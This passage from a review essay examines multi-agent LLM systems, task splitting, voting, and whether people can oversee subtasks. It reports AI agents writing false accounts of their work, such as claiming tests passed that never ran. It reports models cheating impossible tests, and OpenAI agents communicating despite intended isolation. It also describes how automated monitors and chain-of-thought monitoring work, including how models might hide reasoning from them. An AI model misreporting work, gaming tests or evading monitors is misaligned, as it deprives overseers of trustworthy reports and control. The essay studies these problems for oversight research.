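The traces suggest why. In a financial task, one subagent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. When a team did the same task, only one of its three agents did necessary work. Of the other two, one was given the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and one was given the inventory, which every agent could already see.

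On Kim and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale of complexity, the financial tasks scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. They conclude that the result depends on whether the parts of a task can proceed separately. This is plausible, but they reached that conclusion by reading traces after seeing the scores.

It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. The paper describes all systems as matched at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but it reports 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent as for the orchestrated team. Since their overall success rates were almost identical, that would mean the team used about three times as many tokens. If it did, the losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, but some of the gain on the financial tasks may come from the extra tokens.

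The paper's main rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule predicted the result for 15 of 16 pairings of model and test on the two coding benchmarks, though each pairing had only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding, but their statistical checks give it weaker support. When they account for having only six benchmarks, the result that clearly holds is the expected one, that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. The term for the ceiling, which measures whether extra agents become less useful as the single agent improves, is no longer statistically significant. The orchestrated team's loss on Terminal-Bench also shows that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that extra agents will help.

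Larger teams brought diminishing returns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, and with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, an orchestrated team gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Total token use kept rising beyond that point, so the per-agent figure measures how efficiently a team divides its work, not whether eight agents use fewer tokens overall than one.

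### Equal limits on thinking

The budget is easier to control when agents reason without tools. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited each system's thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while a team had to share it. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that required several facts in succession.

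Two of the five team designs split the question, with workers solving the pieces either in sequence or in parallel. The other three gave the whole question to every agent. In a debate, for example, two agents answered and then criticised each other, and in an ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. These are average scores over all four models and two sets of questions:

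| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Pieces in sequence | Pieces in parallel | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. Above that, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from it. With 10,000 tokens, debate and the ensemble had nearly caught up, but the two designs that split the question were still about three to four points behind. So on these questions, the disadvantage seems to come more from splitting the question than from using several agents.

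Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, and it may contain less. In the bus example, the subagent reports only that the depot can charge eight buses. If the grid operator's letter also says that the number falls in winter, that information doesn't reach the orchestrator.

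The inequality describes an ideal reader who makes full use of C, which real models don't do. It also assumes that the team starts with the same material as the single agent. A subagent that searches the web can find documents the single agent never opened, so the argument has limited bearing on systems like Anthropic's Research.

To test the first exception, Tran and Kiela damaged the context that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, solving the pieces in sequence worked better than using a single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is much closer to what a long prompt contains in practice, the single agent still did better. Splitting may still help with far longer texts, as it did for GPT-5 on the counting tasks in the recursive experiments.

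The two approaches also succeeded on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 124 of 1,175 questions were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed. But in 23 of those 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning and not in its final response, which was another failure of the composition step.

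The limits were only caps, and the single agent usually stopped well before reaching them, so it won while using fewer thinking tokens. Gemini's budgets are approximate because Google's interface doesn't report its thinking exactly. The larger limitation is that the questions were text-only, and none of the agents had to search or act.

### Many subagents and little time saved

Splitting a task might produce the answer sooner even when it doesn't improve it. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 examples of eight tasks, such as downloading the right files from a cluttered archive, finding the cause of a software failure and writing a long survey. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer the task itself. It had to create subagents and choose a model for each from a fixed pool.

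Gao and colleagues measured parallelism rate and parallelism gain, which people often confuse when describing agent swarms. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at the same time. The parallelism gain is the time the subtasks would have taken one after another, divided by the time the run took. Suppose an orchestrator starts ten subagents, and nine finish in one minute while the last takes ten. The subtasks would have taken 19 minutes in sequence but take 10 in parallel, so the parallelism gain is only 1.9.

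Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had trained to delegate, had the highest parallelism rate. Its gain was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Kimi K2.5 also ranked ninth of the ten models in average accuracy, scoring 32.8 to GPT-5.4's 50.5. It wasn't running in Moonshot AI's own system, which may partly explain these results, but starting many subagents evidently doesn't make a model good at using them.

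The gain can overstate the time saved because it compares a run only with the same subtasks done in sequence. If two subagents do identical work in parallel, the duplicate work adds to the sequential time and improves the ratio, but saves the user no time. Comparing the run with one capable agent doing the whole job would avoid this problem.

SwarmBench doesn't provide that comparison, because its single-agent baselines are the cheaper models from the subagent pool. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 and GPT-5-mini working alone scored 24.4, but that gap reflects a stronger model and probably a larger budget as well as the split. A fairer baseline is Ruan and colleagues' AOrchestra, which runs its subagents one at a time. With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator in both systems, the parallel system scored 48.8 and AOrchestra scored 36.0 on questions about many long documents. On wide web searches they scored 38.7 and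 38.6, so any benefit from running subagents in parallel there had to be in speed or cost.

A language model also graded how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the pieces and combined the results. It consistently gave the lowest grades for combining. When Gao and colleagues gave notes from earlier runs to GPT-5.4, its score on finding software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4. The most useful notes described what each subagent model was good at.

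### How teams fail

A score shows that a team lost, but not where it went wrong. The usual classification of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what seems to be an early version, in which experts identified 14 kinds of failure in five frameworks on 150 tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger collection, with more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts developed the categories by reading traces, and a language model then helped label runs at scale. Kim and colleagues report agreement between labels of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

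The failures fall into three groups, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of the individual kinds:

- **System design:** an agent ignores its instructions, repeats a step or loses track of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information, ignores what another agent told it, or guesses when it should have asked.
- **Verification:** an agent stops too early, skips a check or approves a wrong result.

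*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in forecasting. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

High agreement shows that people can apply the labels consistently, not that splitting the task caused the failures. A single agent can also ignore instructions or repeat a step. Studies that collect only failed runs, such as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), can't show how often the same behaviour occurs in successful runs. That study also notes that one failure may have several interacting causes.

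Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Single agents left out something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated teams. Independent agents left things out about as often as single agents, which suggests that the benefit came from comparing the agents' results.

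The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. This figure estimates the extra work in the traces caused by failures between agents, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### The arithmetic of long chains

When every step has to be right, small error rates add up quickly. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable:

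0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step of a 100-step task is 99% reliable and errors are independent, nearly two runs in three contain at least one mistake. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% raises the chance of a flawless run to about 90%. For a task of a million steps, 99.9999% reliability per step gives about a 37% chance of a flawless run.

In real work, mistakes can often be fixed. Carlini's agents broke their compiler many times, but the tests exposed the faults and later sessions repaired them. The formula applies when mistakes go uncaught and any one of them ruins the result. It may also help explain why deeper recursion hurt weaker models.

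Splitting a task doesn't remove this problem, and on its own it can make matters worse by adding messages that agents may misread. Its advantage is that small steps take little compute to repeat.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this advantage on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

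Each call to the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, made one move. The model received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. For every move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the system accepted an answer if the first three matched, but needed four matching answers if one differed.

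Suppose there are only two possible answers, each vote is independent, and a vote is correct with probability p, which is above one half. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then:

P(step fails) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes failure about 99 times less likely. Applied to all 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

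| Required lead, k | Chance that a step fails | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

One more vote makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need a huge number of votes per step. In the experiment, the model was wrong on roughly one step in a thousand, so a lead of k = 3 was enough, and the system completed every move correctly.

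The formula also shows why the pieces had to be so small. Two votes count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely match because any move may be wrong. At p = 0.99, giving each call 100 moves would make the whole task about 2.7 times as expensive, and 1,000 moves would make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

### Where the voting would break down

Voting corrects occasional mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. Suppose the model gets one of the million moves right only 40% of the time. The right answer then wins the vote on that move 23% of the time with k = 3, and 16% with k = 4. The chance of a flawless run can be no higher than that, however reliable the other moves are.

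Meyerson and colleagues found signs that the model's errors were not fully independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times, as one would hope if errors were independent. Over the full million moves, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more likely to contain faulty reasoning. This reduced the shared errors but didn't eliminate them. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, which would help as long as those models don't tend to make the same errors.

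The other condition is that someone already knows how to split the task. In this experiment, people supplied the strategy, defined what counted as a step and knew the correct answer to each one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from devising one, and they did not let the models use tools. A council asking whether to buy electric buses has no such list of steps, and voting on the answer to each subquestion can't reveal a subquestion that nobody thought to ask.

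In a more general version, some agents proposed ways to split a problem and others voted on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but people also agree on what a correct split looks like for that task. A vote between two plans for researching chip prices would be harder to interpret, since the more popular plan may not be the better one.

### What predicts a gain

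Splitting a task can work even when each step depends on the one before. The most extreme split worked perfectly on the Towers of Hanoi, which is just as sequential as PlanCraft, where splitting failed. In the Towers of Hanoi, a list of disk positions contains everything the next call has to know and replaces a history of up to a million moves. In PlanCraft, the history was three moves long and every agent could already see the inventory, so the messages only added work. Whether a short message can carry everything the next piece needs therefore predicts the success of splitting better than whether the steps are sequential.

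For splitting to help, the single agent must also be failing for a reason that splitting removes. On the financial tasks, it ran out of room to explore several sources, and in the million-step puzzle, its errors would have accumulated. If one agent can comfortably read the council's four documents, four subagents may save a few minutes, but there is little reason to expect a better answer. The same split would probably help a great deal in a national review of 400 depots, each with its own timetable and grid connection. This fits Anthropic's finding that multi-agent systems succeed largely by using more tokens, which helps only when a single agent can't use them as effectively.

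Finally, something has to catch errors before they reach the answer. Orchestrated teams did better than independent agents on five of Kim and colleagues' six tests, and the puzzle could not realistically have been solved without voting. But voting cannot make up for an unworkable split or an incapable model. When several models in SwarmBench voted on the causes of software failures, they scored zero.

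The checks in all these experiments were votes, answer keys or other models. Gao and colleagues compared their model's grades with human ratings, but only to see whether the automated grader was reliable. None of the tests measured whether a person could judge the pieces. A person could check one move of the Hanoi puzzle in perhaps ten seconds and, at that rate, all of them in about 2,900 hours. Voting replaced that work, but it only picks the model's most frequent answer, so a person would still have to find any mistake the model makes every time.

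## Attempts to make subtasks inspectable

A person overseeing a team of agents may have hundreds of steps to review and little idea which ones matter. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) is a design that shows the user a map of goals while an orchestrator manages the agents. Directing agents one by one takes effort that grows at least in proportion to their number, so Zhou wants the person to set the strategy and leave the procedure to the orchestrator. The design aims for the orchestrator to summarize the agents' work, the user to agree the goals before work starts, and the interface to show where tasks depend on each other or conflict.

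OrchVis separates goals from tasks. Having a ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, and searching for flights is a task that may achieve it. In the main example, a user describes a trip, and the orchestrator proposes goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The user can edit these goals before anything runs. A program then turns each goal into conditions that a computer can test, and the orchestrator assigns the work to subagents. The assignments stay hidden unless the user opens them.

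As the agents work, a verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved and gives it a score:

score = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much preferences count. Zhou gives no value for λ. If it were 0.5, a goal that met three of four hard conditions and both soft ones would score 1.25, the same as one that met all four hard conditions and one of the two soft ones. Because the score alone can hide an unmet requirement, a user should also look at the verdict.

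When goals conflict, such as when an outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the display marks them and pauses only the affected work. A panel then shows the subagents' tasks and some suggested repairs, with the predicted cost and risk of each repair. This gives users more control over how the task is split than the published steps for Kimi's Agent Swarm do. Zhou reports no evaluation and leaves user studies to future work, so we don't know whether the design would help users catch mistakes.

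### Relying on the orchestrator's account

Most of what the user sees in OrchVis comes from the orchestrator, which interprets the request and proposes the goals. If the orchestrator left delivery dates out of the town council's bus question and the council didn't notice, no condition would cover delivery, and the display could still show every goal as achieved. The verifier offers some protection for the listed goals, because it tests conditions by rule and a subagent can't pass just by claiming success. But where the evidence is text or an image, another model has to interpret it first.

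Evidence from coding suggests that agents' accounts of their own work need this kind of checking. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs, using a collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

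A useful report has to leave out most of the log, so that figure alone isn't alarming. But reports were almost equally thin whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code, which is more troubling because a reader can't treat a thin report as a warning. Some reports were also wrong. One said that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another announced a new pull request, although the log showed no sign that the agent had created one.

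The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, whereas a language model had accepted 66. Simple matching couldn't settle these claims, so the share of unsupported claims overall is probably lower. Still, the result shows that a model used to check another model's report may accept claims that the log doesn't support.

The reports also moved closer to the agent's original plan as the work departed from it. This is partly a result of how closeness was measured, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. But the measure doesn't explain why, in the sessions that departed furthest, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

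These agents were mostly describing their own actions. An orchestrator often has to rely on its subagents' reports alone, which gives mistakes another chance to go unnoticed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome, such as passing tests, if the log contains no action that could have verified it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) similarly uses an automated validator instructed to judge the raw evidence and disregard self-reported summaries.

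### What people notice in a trace

People who are given the full trace don't have to depend on the summary, but they still have to find the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. The studies used mistakes the agent had made itself rather than errors planted by the researchers.

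In the first study, participants could step in while the agent worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

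The second study asked people to judge finished answers with the help of different summaries. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format had its own tasks, including only two with wrong answers, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A sensible list of subquestions could similarly reassure a reader who hasn't checked any of the answers.

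In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary interface with one that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Checklist linked to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
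| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the checklist didn't help them catch more errors. With it, they caught errors a little faster but felt surer of the answers they wrongly accepted.

These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Participants could also browse the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. But the researchers wrote the checklists by hand, and a model's version could easily be worse. They also ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace indicated it had been met, even if it hadn't. This may have contributed to the false confidence.

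Another approach is to direct people to the few decisions that need their judgement. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether an automated monitor can find these decisions in a coding session, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The test cases come from sessions in which the user later objected, so they are realistic but leave out harmful decisions that no user noticed.

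### Correct answers without visible steps

An interface can show intermediate steps only if the system produces them. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 arithmetic problems of the form (a op b) op (c op d), where each "op" is an operation such as addition. For (3 + 4) × (9 − 1), the reference decomposition has the results 7, 8 and 56. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each problem twice, once as a planner that split it up and once in a single step.

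Both policies always reached the right answer. Fidelity, the share of the reference results that each policy recovered, was 1.00 for the planner and 0.37 for the single-step policy. A response that gives only 56 contains one of the three results, which probably accounts for most of the 0.37. The experiment therefore shows little except that a model answering in one step doesn't list its steps. But it does illustrate why a developer can't tell from a score for final answers whether a person would have anything to inspect.

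People agree on what a correct split looks like here, as they do in Meyerson and colleagues' multiplication test, so the experiment avoids the hard part of judging a split. It also didn't test whether people could find mistakes in the planner's steps.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues introduced an error at the start of a chain of calculations and counted how many later stages it corrupted. For errors other than tool faults, the average rose from 0.93 in chains of three stages to 4.67 in chains of seven. Tool faults didn't spread, because the model redid the calculation by hand. The researchers acknowledge that the growth is partly a result of the experiment's design, since each stage used the previous stage's result. A single model also performed every stage, so the figures are weak evidence of how separate agents would handle errors in real work.

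The test of repair is more relevant to oversight. The model recovered from 67% of the hidden errors when it received a trusted copy of the earlier value, and from 8% without it, which was no better than the baseline. A person who checks each stage only against its input has the same problem, as OpenAI's labellers would have had with the mistaken marriage proposal.

Running subtasks in separate contexts doesn't guarantee that they are independent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate even though the company had meant to isolate them from each other, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). If agents can share information, even agreement among many of them may reflect a single shared mistake.

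### Proposals for checking the split

*Recursive Oversight Decomposition*, a proposal for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, addresses missing evidence and hidden assumptions of this kind. It argues that iterated amplification was designed for verifiable tasks and does not suit open-ended scientific claims. It proposes that people oversee how the evidence for a claim is divided into parts, using explicit criteria for completeness, instead of judging only the final claim.

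The proposal also includes "ensemble decomposition", which is meant to reduce the effect of a model's bias. If this means comparing several splits of the same question, one split might include the bus delivery date that another missed. The comparison would help less if all the models overlooked the same thing. Experiments are planned in formal mathematics and biology, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026.

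*Eureka* (2026), a system for automated scientific discovery, gives a precise account of what checking the pieces would have to achieve. Let y₁ to yₘ be the results of the subtasks, Φᵢ the requirement each must satisfy, and Γ the operation that combines them. If a merge check M accepts the combination, then:

Φ₁(y₁) ∧ … ∧ Φₘ(yₘ) ∧ M(y₁, …, yₘ) = 1 ⇒ Φ(Γ(y₁, …, yₘ))

The unnumbered Φ is the requirement on the larger task. Applying this rule from the leaves upwards proves that the final result is sound, provided that no check ever accepts a bad result, even if some checks fail to recognise good ones.

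Most of the difficulty is in M, which would have to reject any plan that leaves out a necessary subquestion. A mathematician can often state what the parts of a proof must establish, but nobody can write such a check for most practical questions. *Eureka* uses automated checks, so the theorem doesn't show that people could judge the pieces.

The project page for *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposes making task splits easier to judge by training a model to write subtasks in a fixed format and keep each within a weaker model's ability, while still rewarding correct final answers. But whether a weaker model can do a subtask is only a rough guide to whether a person can check it, and the project leaves open whether good behaviour on subtasks carries over to the whole task.

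### From a stored trace to a correction

Almost any agent system can produce a record, but some records are too long for anyone to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studied failed runs from two public collections and excluded seven of the 203 because their traces exceeded 200,000 characters, which it considered more than any person or model reads in one pass. The investigators of the July incident had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They didn't notice their main research model lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they weren't confident they would have detected it.

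A record must be designed more carefully if a person is to understand it. Ought's design, for example, let developers open a single model call and see its prompt. But a record that shows only selected information can also hide the steps. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) helps people oversee automated research through AI-written papers, reviews and scores, without examining the system that produced them. These may be the right things to read when choosing which findings deserve attention, but a convincing paper can omit a failed experiment.

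A clear record is useful only if someone reads it and acts on it. A code reviewer does this by refusing to merge a faulty change, and a reader does it by opening a cited source and correcting the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers, which found that they usually relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that someone has to establish how reliable human oversight is, because approval can make an unvalidated result look as though a person has verified it. A suitable test of OrchVis would count how many faulty goals and subtasks users correct before the final answer, and how many they approve.

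## Why the performance use spread and the oversight use did not

For each main case, the table shows who chose how to split the task, whether someone could judge a piece on its own, who did so, and what resulted.

| Case | Who chose the split | Can someone judge a piece alone? | Who judged the pieces | Did a person's judgement train or correct anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy amplification experiments, 2018 | Researchers | Yes, with patience | Nobody | No |
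| OpenAI's book summariser, 2021 | A fixed program | Yes at the leaves, partly above them | Paid labellers, on sampled nodes | Yes, it trained the model |
| Ought's question-answering programs | Developers | Yes | Developers who had the right answers | Yes, it corrected the programs |
| Anthropic's test of split reasoning, 2023 | The model | Usually | Nobody | No |
| Elicit's systematic reviews | The model, with edits by the user | Yes | Users, if they choose to | Yes, it corrects that review |
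| Recursive language models | The root model | Often | Nobody | No |
| Claude's Research feature | The lead agent | Often | Developers and testers, mostly on whole reports | Yes, it changed the prompts |
| Kimi's Agent Swarm | A trained orchestrator | In the published examples | Nobody, as far as Moonshot AI has published | No, the final score trained the orchestrator |
| Million-step Towers of Hanoi | Researchers | Yes | Other model calls, by voting | No |
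| Translation of Bun | Sumner, working with Claude | Yes | Tests and other agents, and Sumner in part | Yes, mostly by changing the workflow |
| Everyday coding with AI | People and agents | Yes | People, for 68% of changes at one company | Yes, it can block or correct a change |

In every case, people could have judged at least some of the pieces, but in many cases nobody did, or people mostly judged the finished product. The book summariser is the only case in which people's judgements of separate pieces were used to train a model, as alignment researchers had intended. Elsewhere, people used those judgements to correct something smaller, such as a literature review, a prompt or a change to a program. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so some may have used judgements of pieces in training without outsiders knowing.

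### Speed and scores are easy to measure

A developer who adds subagents can soon see whether the system is faster or scores higher. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about research on AI capabilities, which usually has a measurable target, so researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. No standard test measures whether a person can follow a system's subtasks, so a developer who makes them easier to follow has no score to report.

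Some of the benefits of checking also go to people other than the developer. If a misread price leads the town council to reject electric buses, the harm falls on the council and its passengers, and the developer may never hear about the mistake.

If incentives are the main cause, checking should survive where the person who checks also suffers from mistakes, and it largely does. Researchers who use Elicit have to defend their reviews, and software companies have to maintain the code they merge. Citations also fit this explanation. Companies have a stronger incentive to provide citations, which users see and like, than to make sure the sources support the claims. Onweller and colleagues found that working links often led to sources that did not support the claims.

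Incentives are only part of the explanation, because AI companies also pay for oversight that doesn't improve their products. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitors. The company accepted large costs for safety, but the measures it describes rely on automated monitoring and better security, and it doesn't mention people judging subtasks.

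### Too many steps to read

Another possible explanation is that agents now take more steps than anyone can realistically check. Kimi K2.5's swarm could take up to 1,500 steps in one run, which would take 50 hours to check at two minutes a step. Checking the 4,000 steps allowed with K2.6 would take about 133 hours.

The number of subtasks doesn't by itself explain why developers stopped training models on people's judgements of them. In 2021, OpenAI's labellers judged sampled nodes rather than whole trees, and the model applied what it learned to parts of books that nobody had labelled. An orchestrator could be trained the same way. If labellers judged 20 subtasks from each of 1,000 runs, at two minutes each, they would need about 670 hours. That is a lot of work, but a company training a leading model should be able to afford it.

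Sampling is much less useful for correcting a particular run. A person can check a random 50 of 1,500 steps in 100 minutes. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, the sample will contain five mistakes on average, which should be enough to show that the run has a problem. But if only one step is wrong, the sample has a one in thirty chance of including it.

People who check a model's work could do better if they knew where to look for errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence could show them where. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and from more than 420 people, then used the human answer where the model's confidence was low. The combined answers were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

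Sending questions to people could gain little, because people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of them. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On questions about deception, it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The study was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points, and experts might have caught more of the model's errors than these raters did. But the result suggests that sending uncertain steps to people won't make long runs easy to check.

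### Cheaper ways to judge the work

Developers also found ways to get a training signal without asking people to judge each piece. For some tasks they can use verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by running tests or comparing an answer with a key. A test suite can check code far more often than a labeller could, as Bun's test suite did during the project's translation to Rust.

A language model can score work that a program can't. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes language models at OpenAI that read transcripts of a model's work and produce scores that help set its reward. These graders do the labeller's job without anyone having to divide the work into pieces that a person can judge.

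Models also watch for dangerous behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system with several stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computation. These examine the model's actions with tools, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

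People still make important decisions in this system, but a model first chooses what to show them. Under factored cognition, they would have judged small pieces of ordinary work, including pieces no one had reason to suspect.

The investigators rely partly on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such monitoring alongside other safety methods, because changes to how developers train models could make the reasoning less informative.

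One such change is to reward the reasoning itself, so this kind of monitoring conflicts with Ought's hope of training models on people's judgements of their steps. If the written reasoning affects the reward, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and a monitor will then have less to find. In the case that Redwood Research reviewed, some graders had seen the reasoning by accident. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI investigated even this accidental exposure, so its approach is far from deliberately training on judgements of each written step.

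Anthropic also relies heavily on automated judgement. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's Jan Leike calls automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one. In these audits, one model tries to get another to misbehave, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms people, and a third model judges the result. Leike also says that Claude does most of his team's transcript reading.

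These documents don't show that either company compared task decomposition with the alternatives and rejected it. OpenAI's August account mentions better reward models but doesn't say whose judgements they learn from, so people may still judge some individual steps. Leike writes that for much of 2025 Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress, but he doesn't name the methods it tried. The claim that tests, graders and monitors replaced human judgement of subtasks is therefore an inference from what the companies say they use now.

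The inference is plausible because these methods address the two problems with human checking. They cost less than human labour, and they can cover every run. They also have serious weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the companies' own reports. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

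Leike adds that current alignment work is "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce. Once they can't, improving a model's audit score will be like optimising a test that developers can't inspect or fully trust. Iterated amplification was designed for that situation. Methods that need fewer resources may therefore have been a reasonable choice so far, without solving the problem that led researchers to use task decomposition for oversight.

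### Work that people cannot split well

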